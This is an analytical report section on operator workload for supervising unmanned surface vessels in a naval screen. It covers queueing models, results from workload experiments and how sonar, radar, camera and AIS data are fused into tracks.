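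If a contact takes 30 seconds on average to assess, an operator working without a break can assess two a minute. If 1.4 contacts arrive each minute, the operator is busy 70% of the time. The average time from a contact's arrival to a decision is one divided by the difference between the two rates, 1/(2 − 1.4), or about 1.7 minutes. At 1.8 contacts a minute, the operator is busy 90% of the time and the average rises to 1/(2 − 1.8), or five minutes.

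| Contacts a minute | Utilisation | Average minutes from arrival to decision | One contact in ten takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 | 2.3 minutes |
| 1.4 | 70% | 1.7 | 3.8 minutes |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2.5 | 5.8 minutes |
| 1.8 | 90% | 5.0 | 11.5 minutes |
| 1.9 | 95% | 10.0 | 23 minutes |

An attacker making 35 knots covers about one nautical mile during a 1.7-minute delay and nearly three during a five-minute delay. Delays grow steeply as an operator gets busier because the operator cannot save idle time for a later rush, and a backlog takes longer to clear when there is less free time.

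A utilisation ceiling near 70% would make sense even for workers who never tire. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends keeping repair robots in space to 60% or 70% utilisation, because robots that are busy nearly all the time cannot absorb bursts of work, breakdowns or failed repairs.

The model assumes that contacts arrive randomly and independently at a steady average rate, and that the operator assesses them one at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that assessment times vary a lot, with many short and a few long. If every assessment took exactly 30 seconds, the average delay at 70% utilisation would be 1.1 minutes instead of 1.7. A navy could therefore reduce delays somewhat by sending unusually slow cases to a specialist.

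People can sometimes work on several things at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote help for automated vehicles at road works, found that operators could handle several requests in parallel, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. But Cummings and Mitchell argue that people solve complex problems only one at a time, and identifying a possible attacker seems closer to such a problem than to guiding a car through road works.

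The model also leaves out the time an operator takes to notice a contact. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings reproduced experimental data more accurately when they let delays in the operator's attention depend on utilisation.

Queues can also make a veto useless. Suppose proposals to fire join the same queue as the other contacts and expire after 15 seconds. At 70% utilisation, about 60% would expire before the operator started to look at them. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, applies a similar test to human approvals. If no operator can review an action while it can still be undone, the system has to refuse it.

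### Sharing the work between two operators

If two operators each receive 1.4 contacts a minute and take half a minute on average to assess each one, sharing a queue cuts the average time from arrival to decision from 1.7 minutes to about 1.0, of which 0.48 minutes is waiting. With separate queues, one operator may sit idle while contacts pile up for the other, whereas a shared queue lets whoever is free take the next contact. Both operators are busy 70% of the time under either arrangement.

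Using queueing theory, Bush (2015) found in *Shared UAV enterprise operator pooling framework (SUAVE)* that pooled teams of drone operators performed better than teams that each had permanently assigned drones. But an operator who takes over a contact from a colleague's boat has to learn where the boat is, what it has seen and what the colleague has already tried.

A short handover delay is enough to cancel the benefit of a shared queue. If handovers add five seconds to every assessment, utilisation rises from 70% to 82% and the average time from arrival to decision rises to about 1.75 minutes, slightly longer than with separate queues. If only half of the contacts need the extra five seconds, the average is about 1.3 minutes. A sensible compromise might be for each operator to keep the same boats and take a colleague's contacts only when several are waiting.

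Taking over a colleague's boats is a bigger disruption than taking over a contact. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 18 people watched seven-second clips of simulated drones and were asked the colour of one that had disappeared. They were less accurate when the number of drones had just jumped by eight than when it had stayed the same. An operator who takes over seven boats faces a similar jump, though watching a clip is much simpler than running boats.

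### When contacts arrive together

Enemies have good reason to attack with several boats at once, which breaks the assumption that contacts arrive independently. Suppose the average is still 1.4 contacts a minute, but they arrive in groups of seven, about once every five minutes. The operator is still busy 70% of the time, but the average time from arrival to decision rises from 1.7 minutes to 6.7.

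Contacts can queue even when the operator's utilisation is low. In the formation's quiet hour, an operator has about seven contacts to assess, which takes less than 6% of the hour at 30 seconds each. If all seven arrive together, the last one waits three minutes before the operator looks at it. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning simple tasks would keep a shared operator busy 8.5% to 31% of the time, but warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

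Waymo's *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) says the company has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 cars per agent. To judge how busy those agents are, we would also need to know how often they step in. None of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed that, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

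In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's cars got past more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed and some answers came late, according to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The software could handle a dark signal, and the average workload had presumably been manageable, but the power cut affected many cars at the same time. A jammed satellite signal could similarly affect a group of USVs all at once.

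Planners who expect requests to arrive in bursts need more staff than they would for the average load. A standard rule for call centres adds a safety margin that grows with the square root of the arrival rate. *Staffing under Taylor's Law* (2023) shows that this rule leaves too few staff when arrivals vary more than independent random arrivals would. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled a remote help centre for driverless cars where requests come in large batches, and set the number of staff by the probability that demand would exceed capacity. This method is better for naval screens too, but it requires a navy to estimate how large a batch of requests an enemy will cause.

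*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a queueing estimate that 19,072 remote drivers could support all driving in the United States. If an emergency stopped the cars and they all needed a remote driver at once, there would be 147,000 requests, nearly eight times the number of drivers.

### Vessels that depend on one another

Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and none affects another's performance. The scout boats in a screen meet neither condition. If one stops, its neighbours have to spread out to cover the gap, so a single failure creates work on three boats. Similarly, during the San Francisco power cut, stalled robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam could require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats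 each car separately.

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study for the US aviation regulator, modelled one supervisor overseeing up to 100 delivery drones, each with its own job, but no more than 11 drones that had to coordinate while lighting controlled fires along a ridge. A screen of vessels under attack is much more like the fire mission than the deliveries. Both figures are scenario sizes rather than proven limits, and the study's review of about 100 papers found no field studies of realistic missions.

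Dependence can also reduce the operator's work. An operator who calls a play gives one order to several boats, and software that recognises three radar contacts as the same boat leaves the operator with one contact to assess instead of three.

### Combat and the number of contacts

Neglect time depends on a vessel's surroundings as well as its software. Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race for cash prizes, each using up to 18 simulated robots to search a maze. People kept an average of 9.09 of the most capable robots moving when obstacles covered 22% of the maze, but only 5.11 when obstacles covered 35%. Making a less capable type of robot five times faster also cut the fan-out, from 4.44 to 1.62.

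If combat cuts the scout's neglect time from nine minutes to three, the fan-out falls from ten to four even if each interaction still takes only one minute, and a 70% ceiling allows only two boats. Supervising seven boats would require 1.75 minutes of attention every minute, so the operator would have to ignore some of them, accept a lower standard or hand decisions to software.

The rate of contacts may limit an operator more than the number of boats. Suppose each boat needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes for its route and engine, and each contact takes another 30 seconds, whatever its source. Seven boats then take up 35% of the operator's time, which leaves room under the 70% ceiling for 0.7 contacts a minute. At 1.4 contacts a minute, the contacts alone reach the ceiling and leave no time for the boats' routes and engines. Removing a scout would barely help if its neighbours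 detect the same contacts.

*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) calculates how many supervisors automated cars need when merging onto highways. Covering every possible conflict takes as many supervisors as the largest number of cars in a potential conflict at the same moment. For a naval screen, the equivalent is the largest number of contacts that need a human decision at once.

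### What better autonomy can and cannot fix

Better software lengthens neglect time, sometimes by a lot. In Olsen and Wood's denser mazes, people kept an average of 1.46 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, but 5.11 when the robots could plan a path around nearby ones. If a scout's neglect time rose from nine minutes to 29 and each interaction still took a minute, its fan-out would triple to 30.

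But the interactions may not stay that short, because software usually takes over the easy problems first. Suppose a boat needs help ten times an hour. Nine of the problems take half a minute each and the tenth takes five and a half minutes, so the average is one minute and the fan-out is six. If software takes over the nine easy problems, the boat's neglect time rises from five minutes to 54.5, but the fan-out rises only to about 11 because the average interaction now takes five and a half minutes.

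Olsen and Goodrich note that a more independent robot may need more complicated instructions, which can take more time to give than the independence saves. They add that designers can lengthen neglect time simply by slowing a robot down. A slower scout needs less attention, but it also searches less water and may fall behind the ship.

An enemy can also exploit the software's mistakes. If the software labels a disguised attacker as a fishing boat, the scout's neglect time will look long and the operator's workload will look low until the attack begins.

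## What experiments show about operator workload

Operators slow down and miss things before they run out of time, and their attention drifts when they have too little to do. Fan-out formulas leave out both effects because they count only the operator's available time. Workload is the mental and physical demand a task puts on a person, relative to that person's capacity, so the same seven boats can be easy for a rested specialist to supervise but too much for a beginner at the end of a night watch.

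### How researchers measure workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a widely used workload questionnaire. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often combine the six ratings into one score, which can hide high ratings on individual scales. If an operator rates mental demand and time pressure at 90 out of 100 and everything else at 30, the average is 50, which looks comfortable even though the operator barely had time to think.

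The questionnaire measures how hard a task felt. Hindorf, Bäckström and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making during training of a Swedish navy command and control team*, gave it to ten members of a warship's command team who worked through the same damage scenario twice, once using magnetic symbols on whiteboards and once in a mock ship where the crew fought fires and flooding. The team rated mental demand higher at the whiteboards. This is mildly encouraging for research on unmanned vessels, most of which uses simulators, because a simple simulation can apparently be as mentally demanding as an elaborate one.

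Hunt and colleagues point out that people fill in the NASA-TLX after a task, so it cannot trigger help during it. An operator who was idle for 55 minutes and overloaded for five gives only one set of ratings for the hour. Asking more often helps, but the busiest moments are the easiest to miss. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) asked the commanders of a robot swarm for short ratings about every ten minutes. On one difficult day, only one of the planned ratings fell during a peak in workload, and nobody took it because of the distraction.

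Another method is to give people a second job, such as answering messages, and count how often they neglect it. They may neglect it because the main job has used up their capacity, as the method assumes, or because they think the second job is pointless. Osga, McWilliams and colleagues (2013), in *Unmanned Surface Vehicle Human-Computer Interface for Amphibious Operations*, used reporting contacts as the second job. Several of the sailors explained afterwards that "in the real world" they don't routinely report contacts that pose no threat, so some of the missing reports were probably due to habit.

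Researchers can record heart rate, breathing, voice, brain waves and eye movements continuously without interrupting the operator, but these signals respond to stress as well as work. At the start of a demonstration for important visitors, Adams and colleagues' algorithm estimated one commander's physical workload at 61 out of 100, although the commander was hardly moving. The commander reported a stress level of 83.5.

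Operator utilisation, or busy time, can be measured without subjective ratings or pulse readings, and software can often log it automatically. Donmez and colleagues tested 74 people and found that vehicles waited longer for attention when utilisation was high. But in a log of clicks and commands, an operator who is thinking hard about a contact looks idle, and 30 seconds of routine work counts the same as 30 seconds spent deciding whether a boat is hostile.

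### Workload, performance and situation awareness

Performance can stay the same while workload rises. An operator who identifies every contact in time with four boats and again with six gets the same score both times, but may be working twice as hard with six and have no spare capacity to handle anything unexpected. A demonstration in which one person successfully runs several vessels therefore does not show how close that person was to failing.

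Situation awareness can also change independently of workload. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored automated ground and air vehicles for hazards. Tactile signals, alone or with visual ones, gave them better awareness than visual signals alone and did not raise their NASA-TLX workload scores. A better display may therefore improve an operator's awareness without adding work.

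The participants in that study rated their own awareness, though, and an operator who has not noticed an approaching boat may feel well informed. Factual questions, like those Xu and colleagues asked pilots about the state of their drones, are a safer test. Low workload with poor awareness is particularly dangerous for a screen because the operator has no reason to ask for help. Operators feel no workload from problems they have not noticed, and such problems caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation.

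### Redirecting missiles in flight

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel control 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the participants redirected them to urgent new targets while doing side tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, the participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance, and their situation awareness also fell.

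The experiment did not test any number between 12 and 16, so the decline could begin anywhere in that range. The figure of 12 in the review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues appears to come from this experiment, where it was the largest number tested that people handled before the drop.

The experiment also supports the 70% ceiling on utilisation. Cummings and Guerlain found that being busy 70% of the time predicted a significant decline in operators' performance, and they suggested that the threshold might apply to other jobs. A navy can use a percentage more easily than a missile count, because it can measure how busy its operators are with its own boats.

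Cummings and Guerlain compared their results with studies of air traffic controllers, who did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. The agreement is encouraging, but in both jobs the operator already knows each vehicle's identity. A USV operator must make sense of unknown vessels from a camera picture or a radar track. Performance might start to decline when the operator is busy 60% of the time or 80%, and a navy would have to run tests to find out.

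### Two commanders and about 100 robots

Adams and colleagues studied the two people who commanded a swarm of small drones and ground robots in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. This was the last exercise in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A commander wore a virtual reality headset, chose a tactic such as inspecting the outside of a building, and usually let software pick the vehicles and plan their routes. In one shift, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though some were simulated and they were not necessarily all deployed at once.

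An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, using data from body sensors and a microphone on the commander and a noise meter in the room. Scores of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were overload, which amounts to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The paper's figure of 3.2% apparently comes from dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

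The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the commanders as "frequently" crossing the overload threshold. Both descriptions are fair, because the overload came in many short spells across eight of the 12 shifts. Adams says in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that it lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

A few minutes of overload is a long time in naval combat. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, and an attacker travelling at 35 knots would cover two and a half nautical miles in that time. If contacts arrived at 1.4 a minute, about six would arrive before the operator recovered. Overload was much more common at the busiest times, making up 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes of the visitors' demonstration, when the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

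The longest spell of high workload came when the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting its software with 30 simulated vehicles, not when it was supervising a large swarm. One commander also felt "red lined" when real and simulated drones were mixed together. The software could not be trusted to choose vehicles, so the commander had to select each simulated one by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing among the real ones.

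The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with a fixed average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. This estimate could not rise when there was more to watch, even though watching the swarm was a large part of the job. The physical workload estimates were probably too high because of stress. The study may therefore have counted some stress as overload and missed some real overload.

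Both commanders had also helped to build the system and used it for several hours a week. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but give no performance scores to show whether they made more mistakes when overloaded. The study is strong evidence that an expert can direct a large swarm through group orders, but it does not establish that a newly trained sailor could.

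Identification was much easier in the mock town than it would be at sea. The organisers had put up printed tags, similar to QR codes, to represent bystanders, enemies, explosives and useful information. When a robot's camera read a tag, software put the correct symbol on the commander's display. An explosive boat carries no tag and may look like a fishing boat. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with real recognition errors might raise the commander's workload. Their team had tried live video in earlier exercises but found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact.

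The designers had also assumed that the commander would be near the action, with fast, reliable links. When the links faltered, the positions on the display fell at least half a minute behind, and one commander recalled, "We were flying blind." The tags stayed where the organisers had put them, but a boat making 35 knots moves 540 metres in half a minute.

In the last shift the two commanders worked together, each taking half of the team's area. The one wearing the sensors was not overloaded and said the arrangement lowered the workload. The other felt it raised the workload, because they had to talk more and work out who had caused events near the boundary. The three operators in the imaginary formation would have the same difficulty when a contact passed from one operator's boats to another's.

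### Sailors, ships' officers and mine hunters

Osga and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the job on a control ship. In it, 32 US Navy sailors, mostly sonar technicians and mine specialists, took one or two simulated USVs from a warship to an area where the boats would hunt submarines. Along the way, they had to avoid other vessels, respond to alarms and report contacts. Sailors with two boats and the original display handled possible collisions correctly half the time and responded correctly to only 38% of alarms (33% according to another passage in the report). On every type of task, they did significantly worse than sailors with one boat.

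The researchers then rebuilt the display so that a sailor could watch the cameras while steering with a game controller, instead of looking away to click through menus. Correct responses to possible collisions rose to 84%. In a later version, spoken alerts raised the share of alarms answered correctly to 95%. Each sailor still controlled two boats, so a fan-out figure is of little use without a description of the display.

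Even with the best display, the sailors missed half of the hardest collision problems, in which only the camera picture showed the danger and radar and other sensors gave no warning. They missed none of the easier ones. Only four to ten people used each version, and the boats relied on the sailors to avoid obstacles, which newer software can often do by itself, so these results do not establish two boats as the current limit. But the project counted its goal of continuous operation of two boats as met because nobody had to suspend the mission. A claim that one person can operate several boats may likewise mean only that the mission continued, even if the operator missed serious hazards.

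In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 people who each supervised either one or three simulated ships. Some were trained navigators and others were video gamers. Each person dealt with two emergencies. In one, the software detected the problem and handed over control, and in the other the person had to notice it and take over. Participants had either 20 or 60 seconds to act.

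People performed worse when they had three ships instead of one, less time, or no decision-support software. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. This result is useful for a navy recruiting robotics specialists, although handling a ship in an emergency is only part of their job. A USV making 30 knots travels about 310 metres in 20 seconds, so an operator who spends half of that time finding the right vessel on the display has little room left to turn it.

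Plans in commercial shipping assign more vessels to each operator. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a "six-ships concept" in which one person supervises up to six vessels in open sea with little traffic, spending about ten minutes an hour on each. Six vessels would fill the operator's whole hour even if nothing went wrong. A 70% ceiling on busy time would allow four. The review warns that it is difficult to monitor even one uncrewed vessel effectively with current displays.

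Some of the larger numbers of vessels per operator come from role-play. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five experts imagined they were responsible for ten ferries from a control centre ashore, and took over one real vessel when it ran into a problem. The test helped improve the handover screen, but the experts had no work to do for the other nine ferries. *From desk to field* reports trials of a shore control centre with four experienced ship's masters and an engineer. The trials exposed gaps in the design and suggested changes that would help operators maintain situation awareness.

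In mine hunting, an operator's workload may depend less on the number of vehicles than on the seabed. One UUV crossing a rocky, cluttered bottom could easily give an analyst more work than three crossing smooth sand. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* divided sonar images from real exercises off Belgium between expert operators and software according to how difficult the seafloor was. *On human perception and automatic target recognition strategies* used a real mine search at sea to compare several such divisions of labour by how well they recognised objects for a given amount of operator effort.

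Research on the people who run USVs is still scarce. In *Are Current Usability Methods Viable for Unmanned Surface Vehicles?*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine engineers and users of civilian boats in China and concluded that current systems suit beginners poorly when conditions change quickly. Many of the US Navy's operators will be beginners for some years because their job is new.

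### Quiet watches and sudden attacks

Attention tends to decline during long periods of watching for rare events. Researchers have measured this decline in people monitoring sonar, guarding airspace and watching for automation failures in a flight simulator.

Sonar operators have an especially hard job because real targets are rare, weak and often brief, and the operators usually never learn whether they missed one. *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection and performance feedback* (Mackie, Wylie and Smith, 1994) describes four experiments that tried to remedy this by inserting artificial targets into the sonar display and telling operators how they were doing. The operators detected targets markedly faster, a benefit that generally grew as the watch went on, and they spent more time looking at the display.

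The operators became more willing to report a target, so false alarms rose modestly. That seems a good trade on a quiet watch. If an operator assesses 28 harmless contacts in a four-hour watch and the false alarm rate rises from 2% to 4%, that adds about one false alarm every two watches. A navy could insert practice contacts into a USV display in the same way, but it would need to prevent anyone from ordering a shot at one and remove them all as soon as a real threat appeared.

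Veitch and colleagues found less reason to worry about boredom. Boredom affected people who had monitored the ships for 30 minutes differently from those who had monitored them for five, but the effects on performance were minor. But 30 minutes is only an eighth of a four-hour watch, and the participants knew they were in an experiment where something would probably happen. Adams and colleagues recorded no estimates of underload, though their commanders had a busy mission and people talking to them. Neither result is much evidence about the third hour of a night patrol.

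In the imaginary formation, each operator would receive contacts nearly 30 times as fast during an attack as in a quiet hour. Within the first minute or two, the operator would have to abandon a slow routine, work out which contacts matter and start giving orders. A long quiet spell may also leave the operator with an outdated idea of where the boats are and what they are doing.

The drone-clip experiments by Hunt and colleagues give some evidence about sudden changes. The 34 online participants tried to spot the missing drone and rated their workload from 1 to 7 after each clip, which showed between 4 and 24 drones. The number of drones changed by at most two for the first 16 participants and by up to 16 for the other 18.

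After a small cut in the number of drones, workload stayed higher than usual for the new number. For example, ten drones tended to feel at least as hard after a clip with 12 as after another clip with ten. After a small increase, workload was lower than usual for the new number, so people seemed to adjust gradually to a larger swarm. Neither change made much difference to accuracy. When the number suddenly changed by eight or more, these effects on workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease.

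These results suggest that an operator taking over a colleague's seven boats should receive them two at a time, if the situation allows. To reduce an operator's workload, it may be better to remove several boats at once. This advice is tentative, partly because the participants were members of the public. Hunt and colleagues also note that software can do most of this kind of monitoring. Operators would then spend more of their time giving tasks to vehicles and dealing with unfamiliar problems. The experiments also started with a steady stream of clips, so they did not test how people respond after three hours of boredom.

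### Why published ratios run from two to more than 100

The experiments that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed in 2008 ranged from one to 12 aircraft and from one to eight ground vehicles per operator. The range is now far wider, mainly because researchers have given operators different jobs.

| Study | Vehicles per person | What the person did | What the person did not have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
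| Osga and colleagues | 1 or 2 | Watched cameras, avoided collisions, answered alarms, reported contacts | Steer continuously |
| Veitch and colleagues | 1 or 3 | Monitored ships and took control in an emergency | Sail the ships before the emergency |
| Six-ships concept | Up to 6 | Checks each ship for ten minutes an hour | Deal with heavy traffic |
| Cummings and Guerlain | 8, 12 or 16 | Redirected missiles to urgent targets | Fly the missiles |
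| Adams and colleagues | About 100 | Chose tactics for groups of robots | Choose most vehicles, plan routes or recognise targets |

These numbers are also based on different standards. Six is a proposed figure. Cummings and Guerlain found that people did significantly worse at 16, and two is the largest number Osga and colleagues tried. The numbers are not comparable limits, so they don't show that a missile is several times easier to supervise than a boat, or a robot several times easier than a missile.

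The swarm experiment is the clearest evidence that workload depends more on the task than on the number of vehicles. Adams and colleagues' commanders could send out dozens of robots with a plan of eight tactics, because each tactic applied to a group. When the same commanders, with the same robots and display, had to pick robots one by one, they were "stuck in the mud", as one put it, and could not attend to anything else.

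Seven boats per operator is therefore plausible in the imaginary formation while the boats steer themselves and the operator gives orders to groups. During an attack, the operator would mainly have to identify unknown vessels from incomplete information, and the hundred-robot swarm provides almost no evidence about that task. A closer comparison is the collision problems that sailors missed half the time when they had a camera picture but no help from radar. A navy could assign identification to other people, as Draper and colleagues did in their simulation, but it would have to include those people when calculating the number of boats per person.

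The swarm commander also had help from a team leader who passed on instructions, a colleague who ran the software that sent orders to the robots, and others who changed batteries and watched for danger in the field. If the formation's three operators depend on a dozen sailors to launch, refuel and repair their boats, the navy needs 15 people for 20 vessels.

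## Combining sonar, radar and camera data into one picture

In sensor fusion, software combines data from several sensors into one set of tracks and identifications. The result is the tactical picture, a shared display that operators and commanders use to make decisions. During an attack, operators have to identify unknown vessels from this display. Fusion should turn three radar contacts from the same boat into one track, but when done badly it can merge two attackers into one, show a submarine where there is none, or make a position look more certain than it is.

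### What each sensor measures

A radar measures range precisely, from the time an echo takes to return, but it measures bearing less precisely. At five nautical miles, a bearing error of one degree shifts a contact about 160 metres sideways. Waves also return echoes, which can hide a small boat or look like one.

Most merchant ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps an operator rule out innocent traffic. But Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, point out that AIS updates are infrequent, signals drop out, and a vessel that does not transmit does not appear.

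A camera shows what a vessel looks like, which is often the only way to tell a fishing boat from an armed one. But it does not measure range directly, and its images lose detail quickly with distance. If a camera has a view ten degrees wide and 1,920 pixels across, a seven-metre boat seen from the side is about 20 pixels long at two nautical miles and eight pixels long at five. With eight pixels, an operator can tell that there is a boat but probably not what it is carrying.

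Passive sonar picks up the sound of engines, propellers and flowing water. It doesn't reveal the vessel using it, but it mostly measures bearing. A slow submarine nearby and a fast one farther away can produce the same series of bearings, so a vessel working alone has to manoeuvre to work out the range, as *Resolving Left-Right Ambiguity During Bearing Only Tracking of an Underwater Target* (2023) explains. Many vessels tow their sonar on a long cable to keep it away from their own noise. A towed sonar of this kind can't show whether a sound comes from the left or the right, so each sound has two possible bearings until the vessel turns.

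Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo, which gives the range. Sound travels about 1,500 metres a second in seawater, so an echo from a submarine six kilometres away returns after eight seconds. The submarine's crew can usually hear the pulse from farther away than the sender can detect an echo, because the pulse has travelled only half as far when it reaches them. A navy can reduce the danger to its crewed ships by having an unmanned vessel send the pulses while they stay quiet.

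### From detections to tracks

Fusion software first adjusts every report to the same time and plots it on the same chart. A contact making 30 knots moves about 150 metres in ten seconds, so if a report is ten seconds old, the software advances the contact's plotted position that far along its course. It also converts each boat's ranges and bearings into chart positions, using the boat's own position and heading. If a scout's compass is wrong by three degrees, every contact the scout detects at seven nautical miles appears about 680 metres from its true position.

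Next, the software works out which detections come from the same object. It divides each difference between two detections by the expected error, because a gap of 300 metres is stronger evidence of separate objects between two precise radar positions than between two rough sonar positions. Liu and colleagues do this for latitude, longitude, speed and course, then combine the results into one number, the Mahalanobis distance. Their software rules out any pair whose distance exceeds a set limit, called a gate.

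Suppose an AIS report and a radar contact are 200 metres apart and their speeds differ by two knots, where the expected errors are 100 metres and one knot. Each difference is twice the expected error, so the statistical distance is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8. This is within a gate of 3, so they could be the same ship. If their courses also differ by 20 degrees, where the expected error is ten, the distance rises to 3.5 and the software treats them as two ships.

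More than one detection can fall inside a gate. Say the software expects boat B to be 220 metres east of boat A, and the radar detects one object 100 metres east of A's expected position and another 150 metres west of it. The eastern detection is the closer one to both boats. If the software assigns it to A, B gets the detection 370 metres away, and the total mismatch is 470 metres. Assigning the western detection to A and the eastern one to B reduces the total to 270 metres. Liu and colleagues use a standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, to find the set of pairs with the smallest total.

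Liggins, Chong and colleagues describe two more cautious methods in *Distributed Fusion Architectures and Algorithms for Target Tracking*. In joint probabilistic data association, every detection inside the gate influences the track in proportion to how likely it is to belong to that track, although heavy clutter can pull the track away from the real vessel. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible explanations of the detections until later data shows which is right. It needs more computing power but can do better in complicated situations.

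The software then updates each track by averaging the predicted position with the new detections, giving more weight to the more precise values. Combining sensors improves the estimate most when their weaknesses differ. For example, a radar might locate a boat five nautical miles away to within 20 metres in range and 160 metres sideways. Adding a camera with a bearing error of a tenth of a degree cuts the sideways error to about 16 metres.

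Errors in AIS positions come mainly from satellite navigation and are fairly stable, but radar errors grow with range, so Liu and colleagues' software gives radar less weight for distant ships. When either source drops out, the software reduces its weight gradually so that the ship's track does not jump. The researchers tested the system on real radar, AIS and camera recordings from a ship and report that it was competitive with existing methods. But unlike most merchant ships, an attacker will try to avoid identification.

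Finally, the software classifies each track from evidence such as its AIS identity, camera image, sound and speed, then displays it. A correct label can still be attached to the wrong vessel. If two vessels lie on nearly the same bearing, a camera image could belong to either. In a naval screen, the software might attach the image of a trawler to the radar track of an explosive boat behind it. Liu and colleagues' software compares estimated distances as well as bearings to reduce such mistakes.

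*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes tests that combined more sensors, including infrared cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Lidar would add little to a wide screen of vessels because its range is usually only 100 or 200 metres.

### False crossings from passive sonar

Two vessels with passive sonar can locate a target without manoeuvring, because the target must lie where their lines of bearing cross. With several targets, it is hard to tell which lines belong together. If both vessels detect the same five targets, and each line from one vessel crosses all five from the other, there are 25 crossings. Only five of these are real targets, and the other 20 are false ones known as "ghosts".

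A third vessel helps because bearing lines from all three vessels should meet at a real target. If the third vessel's five bearings are each accurate to within one degree either way and are spread over a 90-degree sector, they cover ten of the 90 degrees. They would therefore match about one ghost in nine by chance, leaving about two ghosts instead of 20.

Real sonar does worse because some of the bearings are false. Software usually finds bearings by looking for peaks in the sound from each direction, and random noise produces some of those peaks, as *Broadband Passive Sonar Track-Before-Detect Using Raw Acoustic Data* (2024) explains. If each vessel adds three false bearings to its five real ones, two vessels produce up to 64 crossings, of which 59 are false. Checking them against the third vessel's eight bearings would still leave about ten false crossings.

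Software can also match the sounds on each line, which works well if one target is a tanker and another a fishing boat, but poorly if the targets sound alike. Or it can wait, because a ghost often moves in ways that no vessel could, but waiting gives an attacker time. Sorting out the combinations also becomes much harder with more targets and false detections, according to *Passive Multi-Target Tracking Using the Adaptive Birth Intensity PHD Filter* (2019).

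Recovering from a ghost depends on the tracking method. *Probabilistic Data Association-Feedback Particle Filter for Multiple Target Tracking Applications* (2014) simulated two targets and two bearing-only sensors, and deliberately started the tracks at a ghost position. A method that allowed for uncertainty about which bearing belonged to which target soon found both targets, but the other method tested never did.

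### Sending raw data or finished tracks

The vessels can send everything their sensors record to the control ship, or process the data themselves and send only finished tracks. According to Liggins and colleagues, sending everything gives the best possible result if the link and the ship's computers can handle it. It also preserves faint signals, such as a sound too weak to count as a detection on any one vessel, which software might find by combining the recordings from all of them.

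Sending raw sensor data takes far more bandwidth than sending finished tracks. One underwater microphone recording 32,000 samples a second at 16 bits each produces 512,000 bits a second, and a towed sonar has many microphones. A 100-byte track message sent every ten seconds needs only 80 bits a second. Finished tracks also let several vessels keep their own copies of the picture, so the formation does not lose it if an enemy hits the control ship.

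The drawback of finished tracks is that the recipient may count the same evidence twice. If two estimates of a position are independent and each has an error of 100 metres, combining them gives a smaller error:

1/σ² = 1/100² + 1/100², so σ = 100/√2 ≈ 71 metres

But suppose one scout boat detects a contact and sends its position to two missile vessels, which each pass it to the control ship as their own track. The ship receives two matching reports of one observation. If its software treats them as independent, the display shows an error of 71 metres while the real error is still 100. Liggins and colleagues call this "rumor propagation". The mistake gets worse as more vessels repeat the report:

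| Times the software counts one observation | Error on the display | Real error | How often a "95%" circle contains the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 100 m | 95% |
| 2 | 71 m | 100 m | 78% |
| 4 | 50 m | 100 m | 53% |
| 10 | 32 m | 100 m | 26% |

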